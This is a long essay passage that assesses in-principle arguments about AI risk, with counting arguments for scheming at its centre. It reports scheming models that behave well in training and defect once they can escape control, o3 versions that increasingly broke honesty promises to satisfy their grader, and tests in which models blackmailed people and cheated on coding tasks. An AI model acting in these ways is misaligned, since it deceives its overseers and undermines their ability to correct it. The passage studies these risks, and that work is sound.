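| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

The fall without tools is roughly what LeCun's formula would predict. About half of the known terms are active in a typical example, so 32 examples involve about 240 small calculations with 15 known terms and about 2,000 with 127. If each calculation had a 0.17% chance of error and any error made the answer wrong, the success rate would be 66% with 15 known terms, 3% with 127 and 0.1% with 255. The comparison is rough because some errors would do no harm and a model may not need all 32 examples.

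Code changes the result because the model writes a short program instead of working through thousands of steps. The program has to be correct, but it is hardly any longer for 255 terms than for 15, and an interpreter runs it with practically no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro likewise did far better at long addition when it could run code. Its remaining mistakes came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result.

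Models that collapse on this task may still succeed at other kinds of long reasoning. Koplow and colleagues cite a 2026 manuscript in which OpenAI presents a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem as one sign that models have some capacity to reason beyond their training data. A mathematician can also test a doubtful step of a proof in several ways, whereas a slip in the middle of a long mechanical calculation usually goes unnoticed.

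Koplow and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came from running the code or just from having written it. They let two smaller Qwen3 models use code to solve a problem with 31 known terms, then gave them the next problem with the program still in view but no way to run it. Both models did no better than guessing, even after three chances to revise their answers.

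## Counting arguments for scheming AI

Some forecasts of danger from AI also rely on counting arguments. The best-known one concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can gain power or pursue other goals later.

In *Scheming AIs*, a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2023) gave a rough personal estimate of a 25% chance that standard training methods would produce a scheming model. The estimate applied only to a model that is somewhat more capable than people, pursues goals coherently and understands how its developers are training it. Carlsmith discussed many arguments on both sides, but thought that some version of a counting argument lay behind most of the arguments for expecting scheming.

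### The strict argument

Suppose developers reward a model for each gold coin it collects during a training episode. Carlsmith describes four kinds of model that would get a high reward:

- A model that values collecting gold coins in the episode, as the developers intended.
- A model that values something else that nearly always goes along with the coins.
- A model that values the reward itself.
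- A schemer, which values something beyond the episode and collects coins because doing well in training will help it gain power later.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The models that are not schemers need fairly specific goals to get a high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, making staples or spreading happiness, because collecting coins now would serve all of them.
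3. So there are more possible schemers that get a high reward than possible non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The second step is to assume that scheming would work. The usual reasoning is that good behaviour protects the model's goal, because the developers see nothing to correct. Carlsmith doubts that this protection is reliable, because training keeps adjusting a well-behaved model's parameters and could still change its goal. The model might also never get enough power to justify the effort.

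Carlsmith calls inferring the fourth step directly from the third the "strict counting argument", and does not rely on it. This argument assumes that training is equally likely to select each model, but training may favour one kind over another. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we don't know which food Bob prefers, the number of restaurants is a poor guide to where he ate.

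Training might produce a non-schemer even if scheming goals vastly outnumber other goals. Suppose there are 2^100 (about 10^30) scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the range of possible goals, 100 steps could cancel that ratio, and a large training run may have over a million. This helps only if the steps favour non-schemers. If both kinds of model get exactly the same reward, the reward doesn't favour either, however many steps there are.

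### The hazy argument

Carlsmith is persuaded by a weaker version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get a high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids them. He admits that this argument is "unprincipled and informal".

The number of goals still makes scheming more plausible than an arbitrary story, such as a model seeking reward so that the staff who built it get pay rises. That is possible in principle, but Carlsmith would not give it much weight. Carlsmith also worries that scheming may feel plausible partly because people who study AI risk discuss it so much.

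Someone who accepts the hazy counting argument could give scheming a probability of 5% or 50%, so the 25% estimate depends on further judgments about training and about whether scheming would be a good strategy for the model.

### The parallel with overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope parodied the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Most of the possible networks that fit the training data would overfit, so by the same reasoning training should produce a network that overfits. Their count for four-digit addition wrongly implied that this was nearly certain.

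"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" parodies the hazy counting argument for scheming by applying it to overfitting: there are many ways to overfit, so without a story about why training avoids them, overfitting deserves substantial weight. Many researchers once found this convincing, but the conclusion was false. A large number of possible schemers is therefore not enough to make scheming likely.

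But a capable schemer, unlike an overfitted network, gives right answers on held-back examples, because doing well on tests is part of its plan. Good test results are therefore strong evidence against overfitting but weak evidence against scheming. Belrose and Pope also cite a finding by John Miller and colleagues that performance in training predicts performance on tests, even when the test data look fairly different from the training data, but a schemer could fit that pattern too.

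### What gets counted

Belrose and Pope blame both failures on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when we know of no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice because manufacturers make them to land on each face equally often. It fails for a die's final orientation in space, since dice almost never come to rest on a corner. It also gives different answers depending on how the same possibilities are divided.

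A problem published by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand in 1889 shows this clearly. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle. Then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Three ways of choosing the chord give three answers:

| What is equally likely | When the chord is longer than a side | Probability |
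|---|---|---|
| Each position of the chord's two ends | With one end at a corner of the triangle, the other end lies on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle | 1/3 |
| Each distance of the chord from the centre, along a given radius | The distance is less than half the radius | 1/2 |
| Each position of the chord's midpoint inside the circle | The midpoint lies in an inner circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

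A physical procedure can show which answer is right, but arithmetic cannot, because "random chord" leaves open how the chord is drawn. In 1973 the physicist Edwin Jaynes reported tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle on the floor, and the chord lengths matched the method that gives 1/2.

The probability of scheming likewise depends on how we count the possibilities. If Carlsmith's four kinds of model are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If "schemer" and "not a schemer" are equally likely, it is 1/2. If every goal is equally likely and there are 2^100 scheming goals for each non-scheming goal, it is almost 1. Training determines which kind of model results, so the useful question is which models gradient descent produces.

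### Are goals separate parts of a model?

Some philosophers defend the principle of indifference by restricting it. Michael Huemer proposes applying it only to the more fundamental of two variables, the one that explains the other. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, this rule would allow us to count goals but not behaviours, so it would permit the count of schemers and rule out the count of overfitted networks.

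Belrose and Pope do not accept Huemer's rule, and they argue that it would not help anyway because goals are not fundamental. On their view, called goal reductionism, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people describe some patterns of habits as goals. They contrast this with a model that has a "goal slot", whose contents someone could swap without changing the rest of the model. Such a design would be inefficient, since the model would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case it became useful for another.

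They also argue that a goal written explicitly inside a system may not describe what the system does. For example, a hospital planner might ask a language model for N plans for an operation, score each one for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and pick the plan with the lowest score. As N grows, the planner finds adversarial examples for the scorer, which are plans that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It does not start blackmailing administrators to prevent lawsuits.

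Belrose and Pope take another example from Jerry Fodor, who also argued that networks do not explain systematicity. Fodor attacked the theory of natural selection on the grounds that evolution cannot select frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, since both eat equally well where nearly all such dots are flies. Belrose and Pope answer that a frog's aim is not precise enough to distinguish the two. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, which is easier than giving them a precise aim, and Belrose and Pope think training has the same task.

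This is a good argument against assuming that every network contains a fully formed schemer. But it does not rule out scheming, because a reductionist can describe scheming as a pattern of behaviour in which the model cooperates when people could correct it and acts against them when they could not. Belrose and Pope accept that two models with different goals must behave differently in some possible situation. That situation may be one that never occurs in training, such as a real chance to escape human control.

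### Carlsmith's and Hubinger's replies

In reply, Carlsmith defended the hazy counting argument and accepted its parallel with overfitting. He argued that it was reasonable to give substantial weight to overfitting until experiments showed that networks generalize, and that people should then have changed their minds. He added that if nobody knows which kind of model training tends to produce, nobody has grounds to be confident that it will produce honest ones.

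The point about ignorance also applies to Belrose and Pope, who put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but does not establish a probability that low. To support their estimate, they need their claims about inductive bias, which they state only briefly. They say, for example, that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue.

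Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the parody counts the wrong things. A count over functions predicts overfitting, so it is a bad model of neural networks. A count over programs or parameter settings does not. Consider all programs of 1,000 bits, on a computer that ignores any bits after the end of the instructions. A function that needs K bits leaves 1,000 − K bits free, so

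number of programs = 2^(1,000 − K)

A simple function that takes 100 bits to specify has about 10^120 times as many programs as one that takes 500. Counting programs this way predicts generalization, consistent with the simplicity bias researchers have measured in small networks.

Later commenters applied the same reasoning to goals. A program that consists of the instruction "pursue this goal" followed by random bits specifying the goal needs fewer fixed bits than a program that specifies helpfulness. On this view, the counting and simplicity arguments are the same argument. A critic replied that the conclusion then depends entirely on how probable each possibility is, rather than on how many there are. For example, if a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess at its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

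Hubinger's reply refutes the claim that every counting argument predicts overfitting, but it does not show that a weighted count favours schemers. Carlsmith points out that schemers and honest models both need detailed concepts of honesty, reward and human values, so a schemer's simpler goal may give it very little advantage. A schemer also has to work out why good behaviour serves its goal and watch for chances to defect. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. Belrose objected that theories about programs of varying length do not describe networks of fixed size. Hubinger answered that such theories are easy to adapt, but acknowledged having no airtight proof that deception is likely, and expected to learn more from experiments.

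Others replied that networks avoid overfitting because researchers spent decades finding working methods by trial and error. This is partly right, since choices such as the size of the starting parameters affect generalization, but the image classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained did fairly well even without regularization. The reply is more useful as a warning about scheming, because trial and error works only when researchers can see failures. They can see overfitting at once by testing a network on held-back data, but they may not be able to detect scheming this way.

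### Are friendly goals rare on any count?

Bertrand's problem has three answers, none of them close to 0 or 1. The paradox would not affect a conclusion that held under every reasonable way of counting. One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argued that this was true of a conclusion about human values. The commenter said that unintended goals far outnumbered intended ones among the likely outcomes of training on every measure they could define, including ones that imitate the biases of neural networks.

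The critic replied that the same reasoning would wrongly predict failure at image classification and speech synthesis, which are also narrow targets that no theory of networks predicted training would hit. Language models taught to follow instructions with English examples also follow instructions in other languages. Carlsmith makes a similar point about cars. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but engineers build cars because they do not choose arrangements at random.

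The rejoinder has some force, because a car that doesn't start is easy to notice and a slightly wrong goal may not be. But it supports the conclusion that a model may have a goal its developers did not intend, and a model can have such a goal without hiding it or seeking power. Two of Carlsmith's four kinds of model have unintended goals but are not schemers. Even if exactly friendly goals are rare however goals are counted, the probability of scheming could be low.

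### Goal misgeneralization

Experiments can replace part of the counting argument. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the right and ignored it. The agent stayed competent but pursued a goal that had coincided with the intended one only during training, a failure called goal misgeneralization. A pneumonia classifier had earlier failed in a similar way when it learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray.

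These results support Carlsmith's premise that good performance in training does not determine a model's goal, but they count against the strict argument's conclusion. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of training levels was enough for the agent to learn to collect it, even though astronomically many strange goals would also have fitted those levels. The agent also had no representation of its own training, so it could not scheme.

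Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents from over 100 training sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They report that salient features influence how the agents behave there. Counting possible goals would not account for this bias of training.

### Reward-seeking during one training run

Language models do know a good deal about how developers train them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether such models act on what they believe their grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model that follows the grader and one that follows the developers behave identically as long as both want the same thing, so the researchers set them in conflict:

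1. They made two copies of a model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents that described the grader as rewarding completed tasks and OpenAI's leadership as preferring honesty.
3. They trained the other copy on documents that described the opposite.
4. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty, and compared how often each copy broke it.

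They used documents because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may recognize a test and answer accordingly. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, taken from different stages of one reinforcement learning run.

| Stage of training | Promise broken, grader rewards completing the task | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
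| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern also appeared in 14 coding tests about style, such as which quotation marks to use. The models increasingly followed the grader over users or developers as training went on. Their preferences changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so the later models had not simply become more willing to believe documents.

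This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can change which motive a model acts on, but it does not show that the late model was a schemer. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking includes both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants approval in order to protect some other goal, and only the second could be a schemer. If the late model simply valued approval, then training had favoured one of the specific goals that are rare according to the strict counting argument.

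The result may also not apply to every model. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. The project used Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. A course project on a different model does not refute the result for o3, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

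### Which traits spread

A newer line of research asks why a trait becomes more common during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the change in the share of responses that show a trait is

Δs̄ = Cov(w, s)/w̄

Here s is 1 if a response shows the trait and 0 otherwise, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that response's probability, before rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1. The average of w is w̄, and Cov(w, s) measures how much w and s rise together. Suppose 10% of responses show a trait, with w = 0.6 for those and 0.5 for the rest. After one step, the share showing the trait is 0.06/0.51, or about 11.8%.

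A reward can affect a trait it does not measure. In one experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, and a separate trait was correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, closely following the equation.

The equation shows why counting possible goals reveals so little about whether a model will scheme. If scheming and honest responses earn exactly the same reward, selection does not change their shares, and the result depends on how common each was at the start. If either kind starts at zero, selection alone cannot create it. If honest responses gain even 1% on scheming ones at every step, they overcome an initial disadvantage of 2^100 to 1 in about 7,000 steps. The same would be true of scheming responses if they had the advantage. Real training does not follow the equation exactly, because changing a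 network's parameters for one response also affects others.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring the separate pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward, because they can gain from training in all of them, while a habit that helps in one environment gains only from training there. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety similarly lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare.

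These predictions concern reward-seeking more directly than scheming. A schemer also has one strategy that works everywhere, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that it must also reason that it should seek reward only as long as this serves its long-term goal. If this condition never matters during training, the model may lose it and just seek reward. The strength of this effect is an empirical question. One test would be whether a reward-seeking model stops trying to please its grader once it believes that the grader can no longer affect it.

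## How much weight an in-principle argument deserves in a risk forecast

Even a reader who finds a proof of safety 90% convincing has to decide what to expect if the proof is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. Let X be the catastrophe and let A be the claim that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. This is the only one of these numbers that a risk assessment normally provides. Suppose an argument puts a danger at one in a million, and a reader is 90% confident that the argument is sound but would put the danger at 20% if it failed. Then

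P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.02

The result is about 2%, which is 20,000 times the argument's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the argument's figure to one in a billion would hardly change the result.

The same formula tempers arguments for near-certain catastrophe. In this table, the danger is always 20% if the argument fails:

| Confidence that the argument is sound | Result if the argument puts the danger at one in a million | Result if the argument puts the danger at 99% |
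|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2% | 98% |
| 90% | 2% | 91% |
| 50% | 10% | 60% |
| 10% | 18% | 28% |

At 90% confidence, the chance of avoiding the catastrophe rises from 1% to about 9%.

The 20% has to come from outside the argument, and Ord and colleagues consider it the hardest number to estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. It also considers the objection that this reasoning would justify forbidding almost anything because of a tiny chance of disaster, and answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. That is true, but many of those probabilities come from in-principle arguments.

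### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues distinguish failures in an argument's background theory, its model of the particular case, and its calculations. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

Forecasts that apply a theorem to machine learning assume that the theorem's mathematical model fits real learning problems. The forecasts drawn from Stone's theorem and the no-free-lunch theorem failed because that assumption was wrong. The proofs were already reliable, so rechecking them would have made people more confident in the theorems without exposing the error.

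Even published science contains serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound, since many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument about machines that nobody has built probably deserves less confidence than a typical paper.

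A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Before physicists started a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, a safety analysis put the risk of it destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The reasoning was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space without visible disasters. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

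A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, both fail only 1% of the time, and the 2% in the example falls to 0.2%. But the forecasts that machine learning would fail, based on the curse of dimensionality and the no-free-lunch theorem, were not independent, because both treated real tasks as arbitrary members of a huge class of functions. That assumption was wrong, so both forecasts failed.

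### Famous predictions about AI

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) assessed how well people had predicted AI, using 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Experts' dates were about as scattered as everyone else's, with a standard deviation of 26 years compared with 27. Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future, whenever they were made.

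Armstrong and colleagues also studied five famous AI predictions. In 1955 several leading computer scientists proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where they expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on problems such as language and abstraction. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, compared AI research to alchemy. He correctly predicted that the optimism would fade and that computers would struggle with ambiguity and context. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that any reasonable observer at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group more than Dreyfus. But Dreyfus went too far when he concluded that researchers could make no direct progress towards building intelligent machines with digital computers.

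In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word of it. He concluded that a computer running a program would not understand either. Searle set no limit on what such a program could do, so his Chinese room argument seems to make no predictions, but Armstrong and colleagues extracted some from the intuitions behind it. One was that AI based on hand-written symbols would fail, which they judged correct. Another was that a project using brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than one using ordinary programming, which they thought it was too early to judge. Language models running on ordinary chips have since passed versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and this counts against that prediction.

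The case most relevant to AI risk is Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that AIs with almost any goal would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues consider it nearly certain that an AI *could* develop such drives, since these would help it achieve its goal, but they distinguish this from the claim that AIs very likely *would* develop them, which needs further assumptions. Many people turn down powerful careers and make little effort to become more rational, so anyone making the stronger claim has to explain why AIs would be different.

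All the predictors were overconfident, and predictions from explicit models did better than expert intuition. In a 1999 book, the futurist Ray Kurzweil extrapolated trends in computing. Independent volunteers judged 42% of his predictions for 2009 true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues considered impressive. But an assessment that Kurzweil commissioned counted 102 of 108 as correct. The five cases were chosen because they were famous, so they do not show how often such predictions fail in general.

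### An argument that machines can never rule the world

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make a much more sweeping claim than Dreyfus did. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Their book, published in 2022, claims that nobody will ever build a machine whose general intelligence matches even a crow's. In simplified form, their argument about human-level intelligence is:

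1. The only way to build a machine with human-level general intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
3. No such model is possible for a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. So nobody can build such a machine.

Landgrebe and Smith count the weather and the stock market as complex systems, which are chaotic, exchange energy with their surroundings and change their own parts over time. They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, and say that modelling a brain would take a mathematical discovery more far-reaching than calculus.

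In a review of the book, Simon (2023) accepts that some complex systems are very hard to predict but doubts that intelligence requires predicting them. People cope with hurricanes and market crashes without an adequate model, using rough and often mistaken approximations, so a machine may not need one either.

Simon also distinguishes copying a particular brain from building another system with the same general abilities. Meteorologists may be unable to predict exactly where a hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave like hurricanes in general. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, not a logical one.

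The first step now looks especially weak. Landgrebe and Smith considered and rejected other routes to general intelligence, but developers trained language models without a predictive model of anyone's brain. The comparison with perpetual motion fails because the argument about modelling applies only to machines built from such a model, whereas conservation of energy applies to every possible engine.

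The book also says conversation machines are "doomed to fail". Today's models converse fluently, which refutes that forecast if it concerns behaviour. According to The Portobello Bookshop, a second edition applies the argument to language models such as ChatGPT. The broader claim about general intelligence is harder to test, because current models do some expert work very well but still make mistakes on easy tasks.

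Even if the argument were sound, it would not eliminate the danger. Landgrebe and Smith argue that runaway self-improvement requires general intelligence, because an AI would first have to persuade people to help it, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that less powerful AI might also pose existential risks.

Suppose a reader is 80% confident in each of the argument's first four steps. If the steps are independent, the argument has a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance of being sound and a 59% chance of failing. If the danger is 20% when the argument fails, the overall danger is still about 12%, even ignoring any danger from less powerful AI.

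### An argument that everyone will die

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a case for near-certain catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligent AI with current methods. Their argument, which they present largely through stories and analogies, can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. Training gives an AI preferences that its developers did not intend and cannot predict.
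2. Almost any such preferences, if an AI pursued them far enough, would leave no room for people.
3. A superintelligent AI would be able to kill everyone.
4. Developers cannot fix the problem by trial and error, because the first failure with a superintelligent AI would be the last.

They compare training with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but gave them a taste for ice cream. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". This is a form of counting argument, so whether it holds depends on which preferences training favours.

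With 80% confidence in each step, the argument again has a 41% chance of being sound. If catastrophe is 99% likely when it is sound and 20% likely when it isn't, the total is about 52%. A total of 95% would require nearly 99% confidence in every step. The steps are probably not independent, since an AI far more capable than people would make both the third and fourth more likely. The total could therefore be higher.

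Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticize the argument for lacking evidence. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for an existing superintelligent AI that wants to kill people, and say that Yudkowsky and Soares don't have one. The book's online appendix lists bad behaviour by current models, such as blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is harmful but recognizably human, so it does not support a theory of alien preferences.

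They also reject the comparison between training and evolution. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains very little of what a brain learns, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They think training is more like upbringing. Children raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

Against the fourth step, they argue that AIs will pass through many intermediate levels of power, such as that of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. Developers can find and fix problems at those levels, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

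Some readers of Barnett and colleagues replied on the Effective Altruism Forum. One pointed out that developers choose a loss and an update rule rather than the parameters themselves, and that those instructions would easily fit into DNA, so developers have less control than the comparison suggests. Another argued that preferences don't have to be alien to be dangerous, because a single person with that much power would be dangerous too. A third reply was that some failures may appear only in very capable systems.

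The complaint about testability also applies to the opposite forecast. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful and stay friendly predicts friendly chatbots today, and so does someone who expects it to turn on people later. Friendly chatbots are therefore little evidence for either forecast over the other.

Barnett and colleagues make a good case that the evidence does not support near-certainty. Their case for safety through trial and error is weaker. Developers fixed the problems of earlier models because users could see them, but tests may not reveal scheming. Højmark and colleagues' tests of o3 now provide some evidence on the first step. They suggest that training can favour a motive that developers did not intend, in this case wanting to please a grader, though that motive is neither alien nor very hard to predict.

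### What a list of failed arguments can show

The many failed in-principle arguments about AI make the next one seem more likely to fail than it is, because people remember failed arguments better than sound ones. Suppose 10 out of 100 arguments fail, and people still discuss nine in ten of the failures but only one in ten of the sound arguments. They will discuss nine of each, so half of all such arguments will seem to fail. Few people write essays about the theorem that no program can shorten every file, because engineers just work within it. A collection of arguments that misjudged deep learning is an extreme case of this bias, since every argument in it was chosen for having failed.

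Forecasts that something will never be done also distort the record, because a single success can prove them wrong but the passage of time can't confirm them. At any given time, a tally of these forecasts can contain only wrong forecasts and undecided ones.

A single counterexample can refute a claim that something is impossible, but not a claim that it is likely. Bender and Koller's forecast about arithmetic failed as soon as one language model could add. A forecast that catastrophe is 90% likely would not fail because one model behaved well, and even a good outcome would be only moderately strong evidence against it. Most of the famous failures were claims that machines could not do something, so they are a better guide to new claims of that kind than to claims about what goals AI will probably have. The failed prediction that large networks would overfit is a closer precedent for claims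 about goals, although scheming is harder to detect than overfitting.

When an argument that AI cannot feasibly gain some capability fails, forecasters should raise their estimate of the dangers that depend on that capability, if they change it at all. Van Rooij and colleagues argued that engineers could not feasibly build human-like AI. If they had been right, dangers that require human-like AI would have been remote. Their argument failed, which removes that reason for reassurance. How much the estimate should rise depends on how such systems would behave, which is outside the argument's scope.

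### Proofs that language models must hallucinate

Some impossibility proofs are correct and apply to real systems but are little help in predicting how well those systems will work. A language model hallucinates when it states something false as though it were true. In 2023 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that a language model must sometimes hallucinate if it is calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match how often things are true. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody could work out from other facts. For these facts, the hallucination rate must be at least close to the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a calibrated model should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong when it generates them.

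In 2024 Ziwei Xu and colleagues proved more generally that, for any list of language models that a computer program could generate, there is a computable question-answering task on which every model in the list makes mistakes. They constructed the task by choosing correct answers that differ from the models' answers, much as one can construct a sequence of bits that any given prediction program gets wrong.

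Xu and colleagues' proof also applies to people, if human thought is computable. It counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies to a model that has learned to imitate the distribution of its training text. Further training can make a model decline to answer, though this makes it somewhat less calibrated in their sense. In 2025 they and two colleagues argued that models often guess because standard tests give no credit for admitting ignorance.

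The proofs allow models to differ widely in how often they guess. Suppose one model guesses on 60% of the questions it cannot answer correctly, and another on 4%. The proofs apply equally to both, so they cannot explain the fifteenfold difference. A low guessing rate does not by itself make a model useful, since a model that never answered would score 0%.

The proofs refute the claim that a language model could answer every possible question correctly, but they do not support a forecast that models will remain too unreliable for a particular job. That forecast depends on how often the model is wrong on that job and whether it flags uncertain answers.

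### Combining arguments with trends

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022) that forecasters should not rely on current trends alone, even if in-principle arguments are unreliable. Larger models often gain abilities that smaller ones lacked, so trends in existing systems can miss important changes. Comparisons with people are a second guide, but they make it easy to assume that AIs will be like us. The third is a thought experiment, such as asking what a perfect optimizer would do in the AI's place.

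In another thought experiment, Steinhardt considers an AI that does most of its learning while in use. Its behaviour might then depend less on its original training and more on whatever drives it already had. The change could be sudden, because learning during use is much faster than gradient descent.

Steinhardt also wrote that thought experiments often ignore how networks generalize and impose neat concepts, such as "goals", that may not fit real systems. Early thought experiments imagined a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, whereas Steinhardt expected many systems with a continuous range of abilities.

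In *Anchor weights for ML*, Steinhardt gave current machine learning a weight of 4, the study of complex systems 3, and thought experiments 2. He thought it defensible to give current systems twice or half the weight of thought experiments, but not to favor either by five to one. These numbers are personal judgments, and one commenter objected that the right weights depend on the question. Still, the advice to consider both fits the record fairly well. Trends in test scores would not have revealed that a model might behave well only to avoid correction, and thought experiments alone could not have shown how readily networks generalize.

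A forecast based on a trend also needs a bridging premise, which is that the trend will continue or carry over to other tasks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a trend by asking whether it would have held if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, seems to pass this test, although it may depend on a free market.

Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", which covers the evolution of life as well as technology, does not hold up, because meteor impacts could have delayed evolution by millions of years and the ancient Greeks could have started a small industrial revolution. A forecaster therefore has better grounds for extending a trend in computing than for relying on a law meant to cover all of history.

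### Four checks for a reader

A reader who can't judge the mathematics of an argument can still ask four questions about the forecast drawn from it:

- What does the argument average over or count? The coin-toss result about thumbnail images gives equal weight to every way of sorting them, including all the ways nobody would ever want. An argument that most possible goals are dangerous also has to say how it weights the goals.
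- Would people fail the same proof? Some philosophers have used Gödel's theorems to argue that machines cannot think as people do. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this treats a real computer as a perfect logician that instantly knows everything it can prove, which no person is either. If people fail a standard and still manage the task, the task does not require that standard.
- Which changes of design would escape it? Adding hidden units escapes Blum and Rivest's result, and writing out the steps escapes the limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. By contrast, no change of design lets a learner predict messages encrypted with a one-time pad if it never sees the pad.
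- What observation would refute it, and would that observation come in time? For a claim that machines can't do something, a single working machine is enough. For a claim that AI will kill everyone, the decisive observation would come too late to be useful, so its supporters need to say what they expect to see in weaker systems first. People who dismiss the danger should likewise say which behaviour in those systems would change their minds.
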